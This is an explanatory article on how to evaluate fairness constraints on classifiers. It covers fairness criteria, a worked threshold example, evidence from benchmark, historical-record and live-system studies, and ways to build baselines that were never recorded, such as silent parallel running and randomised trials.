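# Evaluating fairness constraints on classifiers when baselines or data are missing

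## Fairness constraints and what it takes to evaluate them

A fairness constraint is a limit on how differently a classifier may treat groups of people. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into approved and refused, or benefit claims into investigated and paid without a check. Anti-discrimination law in many countries forbids unjustified differences in treatment by race, sex and other protected attributes. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have developed ways to build this prohibition, or something close to it, into the model.

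Checking that a classifier satisfies a fairness constraint on a data set is fairly easy. Finding out whether the constrained model makes better decisions than would have been made without it is much harder, and requires information that many organisations never collected.

### From score to decision

Most classifiers make decisions in two steps. First, a model computes a score from what the organisation knows about a case, such as an applicant's income and payment history. The score estimates how likely the case is to be a positive, meaning that it has the property the organisation is looking for (for example, that an applicant will repay or that a claim is fraudulent). The classifier then selects every case with a score above a threshold and no others.

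The right threshold depends on how bad it is to wrongly select someone compared with wrongly passing them over. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that if the two mistakes are equally bad, selecting everyone whose true probability exceeds one half gives the fewest errors. If wrongly selecting someone is worse, the threshold should be higher.

A "positive" decision can be an opportunity, such as an interview for a job candidate, or a burden, such as an investigation for a benefit claimant. The same rate can therefore measure either one, depending on the system.

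### Rates and criteria

Nearly everything that follows uses four rates, computed separately for each group. The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier selects. The base rate is the share of the group that is actually positive. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier selects, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it selects.

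Demographic parity is a simple constraint that requires equal selection rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two old criticisms of it. First, a firm could select carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still satisfy the constraint, as long as the selection rates matched. Second, if base rates differ between groups, the constraint rules out a classifier that makes no mistakes.

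Their alternative, equalised odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, but the chances of people who would default can differ by group. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria. Checking either criterion requires knowing who was truly positive. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) defend demographic parity for this reason in *Fairness Constraints*, for settings such as recruitment where the only records are past human decisions that shouldn't be trusted.

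The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity. It uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In US hiring regulation, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a regulator's rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) finds the two confused in popular fairness software. The rule's official status may soon change, because a proposal to rescind the commission's decades-old guidelines on inadvertent hiring discrimination has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

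### The constrained problem

Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the smallest prediction loss, a number that grows with the errors on past cases. Constrained training looks for the smallest loss among those classifiers that keep the groups close enough together:

minimise L(h) subject to |r(h, A) − r(h, B)| ≤ ε

Here h is a candidate classifier, L(h) is its prediction loss, r(h, A) and r(h, B) are the chosen rate in groups A and B, and ε (epsilon) is the largest difference between those rates that the designer will accept. Using the selection rate as r gives demographic parity, and using the true positive rate gives equal opportunity. Equalised odds requires two constraints, one for each error rate. At ε = 0 the rates must match exactly. At ε = 1 the constraint has no effect, so the solution is the unconstrained model.

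The same bound ε can mean different things in different software. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares each group with the average over everybody, while *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) compares each group with everyone outside it. Suppose the overall selection rate is 40%, with one group at 50% and another at 30%. Measured against the average, both groups satisfy a bound of 0.10, even though their rates are 20 points apart. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of documentation sheets for bias-mitigation methods, warns users of one such tool that the difference between two groups can reach twice the bound they set.

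Agarwal and colleagues also loosen the bound a little to allow for sampling error, which is the difference between a rate in a sample and the same rate in the whole population due only to chance in who was sampled.

Tightening ε usually lowers accuracy, and Zafar and colleagues show how large the loss can be in a bad case. They generated 4,000 artificial examples, half of them positive on average, in which group membership was correlated with the outcome. An unconstrained model was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A constrained model brought the acceptance rates to 44% and 62% with 82% accuracy, and a tighter constraint brought them to 50% and 51% with 74% accuracy. When the researchers strengthened the correlation, near-equal acceptance reduced accuracy to 60%, not far above chance. They built the data to make accuracy and equal acceptance conflict, so the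 figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy an actual lender would lose.

### Three places to intervene

To meet a fairness constraint, a designer can change the training data, the training objective or the decision thresholds. Deleting the protected attribute is unreliable because the other features, taken together, often reveal it.

Acting on the data means changing the training set, for instance by reweighting (giving some examples more weight than others), and then training as usual. This works with any learning algorithm, but it gives the least control over the result. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, existing methods of this kind left substantial disparities in the trained classifiers.

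Methods that act on the training objective solve the constrained problem directly. This is difficult because a selection rate stays constant as the decision boundary moves, then jumps when the boundary crosses a case. Zafar and colleagues replace the rate with a smoother quantity, the covariance between group membership and a case's distance from the boundary. Zero covariance does not guarantee equal rates, so the rates still have to be measured after training. Agarwal and colleagues alternate between training a classifier and raising the penalties on the constraints it violates. The penalties determine a new weight for each training example in the next round, and the algorithm stops when neither step can improve matters by more than a small preset amount. The result is a randomised classifier, which draws one of several trained models for each decision, so two identical applicants can get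 different answers. However, the finished classifier does not need anyone's group membership to make a decision.

Adjusting the thresholds gives each group its own cut-off without changing the trained model. Two fixed thresholds are enough for equal opportunity. Equalised odds often requires random decisions for people with middling scores, because there may be no pair of fixed thresholds that equalises both error rates across the groups. In both cases the organisation must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision and must use it, which anti-discrimination lawyers call disparate treatment.

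Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much profit a lender would keep under different rules for setting thresholds. They assumed the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, and compared each rule with the maximum profit, which comes from setting the most profitable threshold separately for each racial group. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The ordering is informative, but the profits are calculated, since no lender ran these policies. The outcome was also default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan.

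### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, and it later becomes clear who was qualified. Group A has 600 applicants, 300 of them qualified. Group B has 400, 120 of them qualified. The base rates are therefore 50% and 30%. An unconstrained model uses one threshold for everyone, and a constrained model keeps that threshold for A and lowers it for B.

| | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
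|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both models | 240 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, unconstrained | 72 of 120 | 28 of 280 | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Group B, constrained | 96 of 120 | 56 of 280 | 80% | 20% | 38% |

The unconstrained model misses 40% of the qualified people in B but only 20% of those in A. Lowering B's threshold makes equalised odds hold exactly. The model then accepts 24 more qualified people and 28 more unqualified ones, so total errors rise from 196 to 200.

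The impact ratio has gone from 0.50 to 0.76, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

No choice of thresholds would have avoided some conflict of this kind. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times one minus its base rate. This gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for A and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 for B. When both error rates match across groups, the difference in selection rates equals (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates), here 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is useless because it selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. Better prediction makes the impact ratio worse. A perfect classifier would select 50% of A and 30% of B, for a ratio of 0.60.

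The organisation could still reach a ratio of 0.8 by selecting eight more people from B, or by selecting 15 fewer from A, which would help nobody in B. Either change would break equalised odds. It could also get past 0.8 without changing any decisions. Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio changes if one counts refusals instead of selections, and in this example the refusal rates are 50% and 62%, a ratio of 0.81.

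The same table shows another conflict. Of the people the constrained model selects, 80% are qualified in A but only 63% in B, so a "yes" is weaker evidence of qualification in B. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general result about this sort of problem for scores. A score is calibrated if, in each group, about 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to be positives, and likewise for other scores. A calibrated score can also give real positives the same average score in both groups, and real negatives the same average score in both groups, only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

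The argument over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, was roughly about this. Critics showed that the score's errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, while defenders showed that it was calibrated, and both could be right.

The theorem applies to human decision-makers too, so a model that fails one criterion may well be replacing people who also failed one. Passing a criterion is limited evidence of fairness. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score combines a feature such as a driving record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, the score is the person's wealth, which directly affects repayment. Most people would judge the two differently, but no test that uses only scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish them. The researchers conclude that satisfying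 their own criterion is not a conclusive "proof of fairness".

### What an evaluation needs

The worked example is easy because every number in it is available. Evaluating a real system requires four things, each for a different part of the calculation.

Evaluating a fairness constraint requires a baseline, the decision process with which the constrained model is compared. An impact ratio of 0.76 is a clear improvement on the unconstrained model's 0.50, but a decline if the alternative was a team of caseworkers whose decisions had a ratio of 0.85.

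Without outcome data showing who was qualified, an evaluator can compute only the selection rates in the table, 50% and 38%. Those rates are enough to check demographic parity and the four-fifths rule, but not to check equal opportunity or equalised odds, or to count errors.

Evaluating a fairness constraint requires data on group membership. An organisation that never recorded who belonged to A and who to B can still report that the constrained model made 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, but not how many of those errors affected each group.

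Evaluating a fairness constraint also requires a stable decision process. The applicants, the thresholds, the definition of "qualified" and the way staff act on the model's output must stay much the same between the measurement and the use. The standard mathematics assumes this without much comment. *Classification* notes that populations change, and that predictions themselves can alter outcomes, as when a school helps a student whom a model expected to drop out. Even a change in who applies is enough to make the results misleading. If the qualified share of group B rose from 30% to 40% and the error rates stayed the same, B's selection rate would rise to 44% and the impact ratio to 0.88. The system would now pass the four-fifths rule without any change to the model.

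## What fairness constraints have been tested on

Researchers have published many tests of fairness constraints, but very few of them used the constrained model to make actual decisions about people. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler surveyed ten years of peer-reviewed studies that assessed a predictive algorithm's fairness on real-world data. A study can use real-world data, though, even if nobody ever used the model in the setting the data came from. The studies fall into four levels, based on how close they come to actual use.

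| Level of evidence | What the researchers compare | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark data | Models trained on a published data set | Which methods meet a constraint on those records, and at what cost in accuracy |
| An organisation's historical records | Models applied to past cases from a real task | The same, with the organisation's own data, goals and limits on numbers |
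| A live system without a control | A working system before and after a change | Disparities in operation, mixed with the effects of anything else that changed |
| A live system with a randomised control | Constrained and unconstrained models, with chance deciding which one handles each case | The effect of the constraint itself |

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) observed in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* that most research on these methods relied on benchmarks or other limited data sets. Published studies are scarcer at each level above that.

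### Public benchmark data

Fairness constraints are often tested on two data sets, Adult and COMPAS. Adult is an extract of US census records, and the usual task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS describes criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, ran 18 variants of fair classification methods on these two data sets and one other. When the training data contained errors, methods that change the data or the training objective often missed their fairness targets. Methods that adjust the finished model's decisions were less affected.

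Benchmarks are good for comparing methods because everyone can run them on the same records, but they leave out the decision. No organisation grants or refuses anything based on a census respondent's predicted income, so a wrong prediction has no consequences, and without consequences to weigh there is no right threshold. There is also no limit on how many people the classifier may select, no staff who can overrule it, and no later outcome that a decision could have changed. The COMPAS data are closer to a real problem because US courts use the score. However, judges don't use the classifiers that researchers train on those records, and critics point out that arrest records partly reflect which populations the police watch most.

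*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2026) uses newer census data to compare ways of training a neural network under a fairness constraint. The main experiment covers 17,917 people in Oklahoma, described by nine features. In these data, 30.8% of white people earned more than $50,000, compared with 20.7% of everyone else. The researchers removed race from the features, trained each model ten times and tested it on 1,792 people who were not in the training data.

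The constraint limits the difference between the two groups' average prediction loss. It does not directly limit differences in selection or error rates. The table gives average results on the test data. In the two middle columns, 0 means no difference between the groups.

| Training method | Index of difference in selection rates | Index of difference in error rates | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
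| No constraint | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Fairness penalty instead of a constraint | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

During training, the two augmented Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty for breaking the constraint. They reduced the gap between groups but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The unconstrained model's error rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across runs, so the smaller differences in the last column are weak evidence of a real effect.

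Kliachkin and colleagues report that the switching subgradient method satisfied the constraint best, but left selection and error rates about as far apart between groups as they were with no constraint. Equal average loss does not guarantee equal rates, so an evaluator who checked only whether the model met its constraint would have missed these gaps. The researchers also note that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to solve constrained problems of this general kind.

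### Historical records

An organisation's own records contain some of what the benchmarks lack. Lamba and colleagues compared bias-reduction methods on four problems, three of which they had worked on with public agencies. The fourth uses public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, so that others can repeat the analysis.

| Problem | Cases | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Number selected | Groups compared by |
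|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 61,192 people | Jail booking within 12 months | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 4,593 properties | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for students, El Salvador | 801,242 students | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
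| Help with classroom fundraising, DonorsChoose | 210,310 projects | Not fully funded within 4 months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

The main difference from a benchmark is that the number of people selected is fixed. An agency with room for 500 people ranks everyone by risk and takes the top 500, whatever their scores. The researchers therefore measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that turn out to be real positives. They measured fairness by comparing true positive rates, because the mistake that matters most in a support programme is missing somebody who needed support.

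They also tested every method on data from later periods than those used to build it. They trained models on past cases, set any group-specific cut-offs on the next cohort, and measured the results on the cohort after that. They then moved all three steps forward in time and repeated them. This is a more realistic test than a random split of old data, because a deployed model is always used on cases from after its training.

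Without any correction, true positive rates differed between groups by 30% to 100%. Most of the methods dealt with this unreliably:

- Deleting the protected attribute helped somewhat in the student and fundraising problems, did nothing in housing, and made the mental health models slightly less fair.
- Resampling the training data, which the researchers tried in six versions, also helped only in the student and fundraising problems. One version produced a fundraising model that selected no projects at all from the protected group.
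- Training many models and picking a fair one removed the disparity in fundraising, but lost nearly half the precision. In the mental health problem it gave up a good deal of precision and still left one group's true positive rate 27% higher than the other's.
- Constrained training reduced disparities slightly in three problems and made them appreciably worse in the student problem.

The last failure occurred because the fairness constraint was enforced at a different threshold from the agency's. The researchers used a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits differences in false negative rates, with almost no tolerance (ε = 0.0001). It enforces the constraint at the model's own decision boundary, usually a score of about 0.5, but the agency's cut-off is the score of the 500th person. Error rates that are equal at one threshold are not necessarily equal at another. Lamba and colleagues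 say that the method may work well where there is no fixed number to select. Testing only on benchmarks without such a limit would not have revealed the problem.

Only separate thresholds for each group consistently removed the disparities without an appreciable loss of precision. Choosing a separate model for each group worked about as well, but in a preliminary test it stopped working when the researchers went back to a single threshold, so the improvement probably came from the separate thresholds.

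A programme can reach the same share of people in need in each group without helping fewer of them overall. Suppose it can help 60 people. Group A contains 200 people in need and group B contains 100, and 80% of the people near the top of each group's list are in need. A single ranking might pick 50 people from A and 10 from B, reaching 40 of the 200 in need in A (20%) and 8 of the 100 in B (8%). Picking 40 from A and 20 from B instead reaches 32 and 16 people in need, which is 16% in each group. Both selections reach 48 people in need.

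*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how fairness adjustments affected precision on the same four problems. In one test period in Johnson County, equalising true positive rates lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the trained models. Over all four problems, precision with and without the adjustment never differed by more than one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84). High p-values are weak evidence that precision was equal, especially for El Salvador, where there were few periods to compare, so the small size of the differences is more persuasive.

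The gain in fairness was large by comparison. In Johnson County, the unadjusted models' true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for black people, and the adjustment brought the two close to equality. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, improved too but varied much more. (Rodolfa and colleagues put the starting disparities across the four problems at 50% to 250%, a wider range than Lamba and colleagues give.)

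Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that the small loss of accuracy depends on places being scarce. When places are few, every group has plenty of high-risk people just below the cut-off, and swapping some for others barely reduces accuracy. With more places, the cut-off falls among people with lower scores, where equalising the rates may take larger adjustments. The loss could also be larger if the model predicts much worse for one group than for the other. Places were scarcer in Johnson County than loans are at a lender that approves most applicants, so the result may not hold for such a lender.

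Neither study shows what happens when an agency uses the adjusted list. The researchers made hypothetical selections from past data and looked up what had already happened to the people selected. Staff may follow a model's suggestions more often for one group than for another, and the help may not work equally well for everyone. Lamba and colleagues give the example of after-school tutoring for students who have jobs. San Jose ran a four-month field trial in 2017, but it tested how well the model predicted violations, not the fairness adjustment. Johnson County's field evaluation was still under way when the researchers wrote both papers. Rodolfa and colleagues leave longer-term outcomes and the legal implications to future work.

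*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. Although the models did not use sensitive attributes, the impact ratio for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group was 0.67 with a logistic regression and 0.58 with a neural network. The network was the better predictor, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734 for the regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative.

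Reweighting raised the impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Alcarva also tried adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, while the first is trained to prevent this. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, which is 2.7 points below the unconstrained network. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule. Reweighting, which acts on the training data, did well at this lender, although similar methods had failed in two of the four policy problems. An organisation would have to test it on its own records to know whether it works there.

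Past records are a poor benchmark when the decisions in them were biased, which is a particular concern in hiring. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues) instead checked hiring classifiers against data from audit studies, in which researchers send employers similar applications that differ in the applicant's apparent group. This makes any difference in response easier to interpret.

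### A live system without a control

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, published in 2019 by Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google, gives an unusually detailed account of a fairness intervention in a working product. The classifier predicts whether items on an unnamed service break a product policy. The service acts against every item that scores above a threshold, so a false positive harms a user who did nothing wrong. Human raters had scored a small sample of the items. Only a small number of users had shared their demographic details, so the team could not set a different threshold for each group.

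In the original model, the false positive rate for items from one group of users (Group 1) was 5.3 times the rate for everyone else. For Group 2, the ratio was 2.18. Part of the difference arose because the protected groups had more borderline items, which human raters were also unsure about. The team's later comparisons, which seem to account for this, start from ratios of 2.62 and 1.76.

Replacing the linear model with a small neural network, without any fairness constraint, cut the ratio for Group 1 from 2.62 to 1.44. Adversarial training then brought it down to 1.04, but such training is often unstable, so the team developed a simpler penalty on the correlation between an item's score and the user's group, which gave 1.05. Most of the improvement for Group 1 therefore came from the better model, and anyone who compared only the first system with the last would have credited all of it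 to the fairness work.

For Group 2, the neural network reduced the ratio to 1.25 (1.37 elsewhere in the paper), and penalties for both groups together reduced it to 1.11. However, Beutel and colleagues found that the penalties narrowed the gap without lowering Group 2's own false positive rate, so innocent users in that group were no better off.

It is hard to say how this affected users, because the team compared the models on the rated sample and reported no live control group. It also left the actual false positive rates off its charts because they were sensitive. The sample reflected the service as it was then, so any uses the old system had served badly may have been rare in the data.

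Other studies of live systems often measure disparities without testing a remedy. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4 million job applications. Amsterdam's welfare pilot and Meta's advertising system are two further cases in which an organisation tried to correct a disparity in live decisions.

### A live system with a randomised control

In a situation like Google's, randomly assigning cases to the two models would have shown what caused the change. The two sets of cases should then differ only in which model handled them, apart from sampling error.

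In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) tested a system that recommended papers to attendees of KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. Users in the control group saw papers in order of estimated relevance. For the other users, the system drew each paper's relevance at random from a range around the estimate and ranked the papers by these draws. This gave a paper whose relevance was uncertain some chance of appearing near the top, instead of always appearing near the bottom.

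Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system, 213 in the control group and 248 with the fair ranking. The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every paper gets equal exposure, fell from 0.33 to 0.30. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations.

None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues concluded that fairness did not appear to reduce engagement much. However, users shown the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts on average (2.7 against 3.7) and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars (0.85 against 1.44), although they saved more bookmarks (0.61 against 0.32). These differences may well be noise, but the trial was too small to rule out real decreases of that size.

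Unlike a classifier, a ranking has no threshold and produces no yes-or-no decisions, so the trial also provides no evidence about selection rates or error rates. The researchers aimed to be fair to individual papers rather than to groups of people, and the stakes were low.

More recent trials show that randomising algorithms in recruitment is feasible. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two experiments with job seekers registered at the public employment service in a French region, with 18,947 participants in 2022 and another 30,973 in 2023. The researchers randomised which algorithm chose the vacancies people saw, and tracked clicks, applications and hires. In *Better Together* (2025), 1,108 applicants completed an interview with an AI system, and the researchers randomised whether the recruiter saw the system's report. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues,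 2026) reports a field experiment on automated interviews and AI assessment. These trials compare recommendation algorithms, kinds of information or ways of interviewing, whereas a trial of a fairness constraint would have to compare a constrained model with the same model unconstrained.

In *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions*, Chiplunkar (2025) registered an experiment to find out what happens when a job platform's wage suggestions to employers ignore gender. The experiment ran for a one-month pilot, but the company's priorities changed and the trial ended before its full launch, so the researchers could collect no more data.

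### Why there are so few trials

Benchmark experiments are far easier to run than studies that depend on an organisation's data or consent. Kliachkin and colleagues ran theirs on a laptop with publicly available data. The Johnson County work came from a partnership that began in 2016, and its data are confidential, as are those from San Jose and El Salvador. Outside researchers also need the organisation's consent to randomise anything, and the organisation can change its mind, as happened in Chiplunkar's trial.

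Trials of fairness constraints also have to be large, because the people who matter most are a fraction of the applicants. To detect a change in a true positive rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, an evaluator needs roughly this many qualified people from the disadvantaged group under each model:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

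For a rise from 60% to 80%, n is about 80, and the trial needs about 1,300 applicants if qualified members of the group make up 12% of applicants. For a rise from 60% to 65%, n is about 1,470, and the trial needs roughly 24,000 applicants at the same 12% share.

Testing fairness constraints also carries legal risk. A company that tests group-specific thresholds risks a claim of disparate treatment. If it assigns other applicants to a model that it knows has a larger disparity, it may have to defend that too. Either way, the trial leaves a written record that a plaintiff could request. US lenders have long run internal programmes to check that they comply with fair lending law, and they may hold a good deal of evidence that nobody outside has seen. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), the first study to document empirically how these programmes work, describes them as probably the longest-running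 example of algorithmic fairness in practice.

Finally, an organisation can present a successful constraint at a conference, but reporting one that did nothing or made matters worse brings little benefit and risks bad publicity and a lawsuit. Published results therefore probably make fairness constraints look more successful than they are, and nobody can tell by how much without access to the unpublished trials.

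## Choosing a baseline, and rebuilding one that was never recorded

The effect of a fairness constraint is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened under a stated alternative:

effect = M(with the constraint) − M(baseline)

M can be any measure the evaluator cares about, such as the impact ratio or the number of errors. Both terms should describe the same applicants, which is difficult because each applicant gets only one real decision. The answer also depends heavily on which alternative goes into the second term, so people who disagree about whether an algorithm made decisions fairer have often just chosen different alternatives.

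### What each baseline is for

| Baseline | Question it answers | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The unconstrained model | What did the constraint itself change? | Both models' decisions on the same cases |
| The earlier human process | Are people better off than before the model arrived? | Records of staff decisions |
| Another constrained model | Which constraint, or which way of enforcing it, works better? | Both models' decisions on the same cases |
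| Random selection | Does the system beat a lottery? | Base rates |
| A fixed legal standard | Is the remaining disparity within the limit? | Current selection rates |

The unconstrained model is the right baseline for judging a fairness constraint, because it differs from the constrained model only in lacking that constraint. An applicant who wants to know whether the old caseworkers would have treated her better needs a comparison with their decisions instead. Comparing constrained models with each other helps a designer choose a method, but all of them could be worse than what the organisation did before.

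Random selection is a useful floor for accuracy because it satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds without using any information about anyone. Apart from chance variation, a lottery gives every group the same selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, 42% were qualified, so about 42% of a lottery's picks would be qualified, compared with 74% of the constrained model's. If a constraint brought the model's figure close to 42%, the organisation could use a lottery instead and select almost as many qualified applicants.

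A legal standard such as the four-fifths rule isn't really an alternative to the constrained model, since nobody would have used it to make the decisions instead. A model with an impact ratio of 0.90 satisfies the rule even if its fairness constraint had no effect.

Suppose an employer's staff used to shortlist candidates with an impact ratio of 0.85. The employer then builds a model with a ratio of 0.60 and adds a fairness constraint, which raises the ratio to 0.78. If 1,000 members of the disadvantaged group apply and the other group's shortlisting rate is 40% in all three cases, staff would shortlist 340 of the 1,000, the unconstrained model 240, and the constrained model 312.

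| Baseline | Its impact ratio | Effect on the ratio | People shortlisted from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 0.60 | +0.18 | 72 more |
| Earlier staff | 0.85 | −0.07 | 28 fewer |
| Four-fifths rule | 0.80 | −0.02 | 8 fewer than needed |
| Lottery | 1.00 | −0.22 | 88 fewer |

The constraint helps, and the constrained model still falls short of both the staff and the four-fifths rule. The figures are consistent because the change from staff to constrained model has two parts:

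0.78 − 0.85 = (0.60 − 0.85) + (0.78 − 0.60) = −0.25 + 0.18 = −0.07

Introducing the model reduced the group's places by 100, and the constraint restored 72 of them. The relevant figure is +0.18 if the employer has already committed to using a model, and −0.07 if it could still go back to having staff shortlist. In either case, the ratio doesn't measure whether the people shortlisted could do the job, and the staff may have reached 0.85 while shortlisting many who couldn't. An evaluator with outcome data should do the same subtraction for errors.

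The example assumes that the model makes the decisions. In high-stakes work, staff usually see the model's output and then decide for themselves. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between the human alone, the human with the model, and the model alone. A constraint that greatly improves the model alone may do very little once staff override the model.

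### How a baseline comes to be missing

A new service that uses a model from the first day, such as a city grant program, has no earlier caseworker decisions to compare with. The city can still compare the constrained model with an unconstrained one. It could also ask caseworkers to decide a sample of applications by hand, although they may decide differently when they know their decisions won't affect the applicants.

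In other cases staff did make the decisions, but nobody kept usable records. An organisation may have stored the files of people it approved and thrown away the rest, or recorded each decision without the facts behind it. Privacy rules can also require it to delete records. A baseline can disappear during an evaluation, as the manual baseline did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

The hardest case to spot is when a new model and a fairness constraint are introduced together. The employer in the example would see its impact ratio fall from 0.85 to 0.78 and might conclude that the constraint had failed, even though the ratio would have been 0.60 without it. An organisation could also credit the constraint with gains that came from the new model. At Google, most of the improvement for one group came from a better model, not from the fairness penalty. An organisation that kept its training data and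 code can build the unconstrained model afterwards, but there may be many reasonable ways to build it. Reviewers of the lender Upstart disputed which model should be the baseline.

### Silent parallel running

The cheapest remedy is to run the models without using their outputs. The organisation freezes the constrained and unconstrained models, applies both to every incoming case, and stores the results where staff can't see them, while staff decide as usual. After a few months the evaluator has three decisions on each case, one real and two hypothetical, and can calculate an impact ratio for each set of decisions on the same people.

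This works only if staff don't see the results and the stored decisions are the ones that would take effect once the model went live. The second assumption is doubtful wherever staff still make the final decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' data from Dane County, Wisconsin, show that a risk score's recommendations can be a poor guide to its effect on decisions. At a first hearing, a judge there either demands cash bail or releases the person on a signature. The researchers calculated the score's recommendation for every case but randomised whether the judge saw it. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, the score recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge demanded it in 25%. In the 948 cases where the judge did see it, the judge demanded cash bail in 26%, a difference of 1 percentage point. Someone with only the first group's data might have expected the score to raise the use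 of cash bail by 11 points.

An organisation can also do this later by scoring old cases with a new model. To do so, it needs the data as they stood on the day of each decision. If someone has updated the records since, the model may use facts that staff could not have known at the time.

### Staggered introduction

An organisation with several offices can introduce the constraint in a few at a time. Suppose a benefits agency with six offices introduces it in two more every three months. In the first three months, the evaluator compares two offices that have the constraint with four that don't. In the next three months, four have it and two don't, and after that every office has it. This suits managers who are unwilling to withhold an improvement from anyone permanently.

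The comparison assumes that the order of the offices is unrelated to how their disparities were already changing. Managers tend to start with the most eager office or the one in the most trouble, and either choice can bias the result. Choosing the order at random solves this. The comparison also assumes that staff and applicants don't carry the effect from one office to another.

If the constraint's effect grows over time, offices that already have it are a poor comparison for offices just getting it, so the evaluator should compare only with offices that don't have it yet. Six offices are also a small sample, even if thousands of people apply, because anything peculiar to one office affects everyone who applies there.

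### Randomisation

An organisation can also randomly assign individual cases to one system or the other, as in the trials described earlier. Every case must then have some chance of going to either system. When staff make the final decision, Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that the model's output affects the outcome only through that decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant that the model had predicted he would flee, because hearing the prediction might change what he did.

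The unit of randomisation matters as well. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?* (not the recruitment study of the same name), describe a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county's child protection agency. Teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a random set of families they could see a risk score from 1 to 20. Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. They contrast this with a trial elsewhere that randomised by team and day. Families there got a new draw with each report, so those reported most often were the most likely to get a score at least once.

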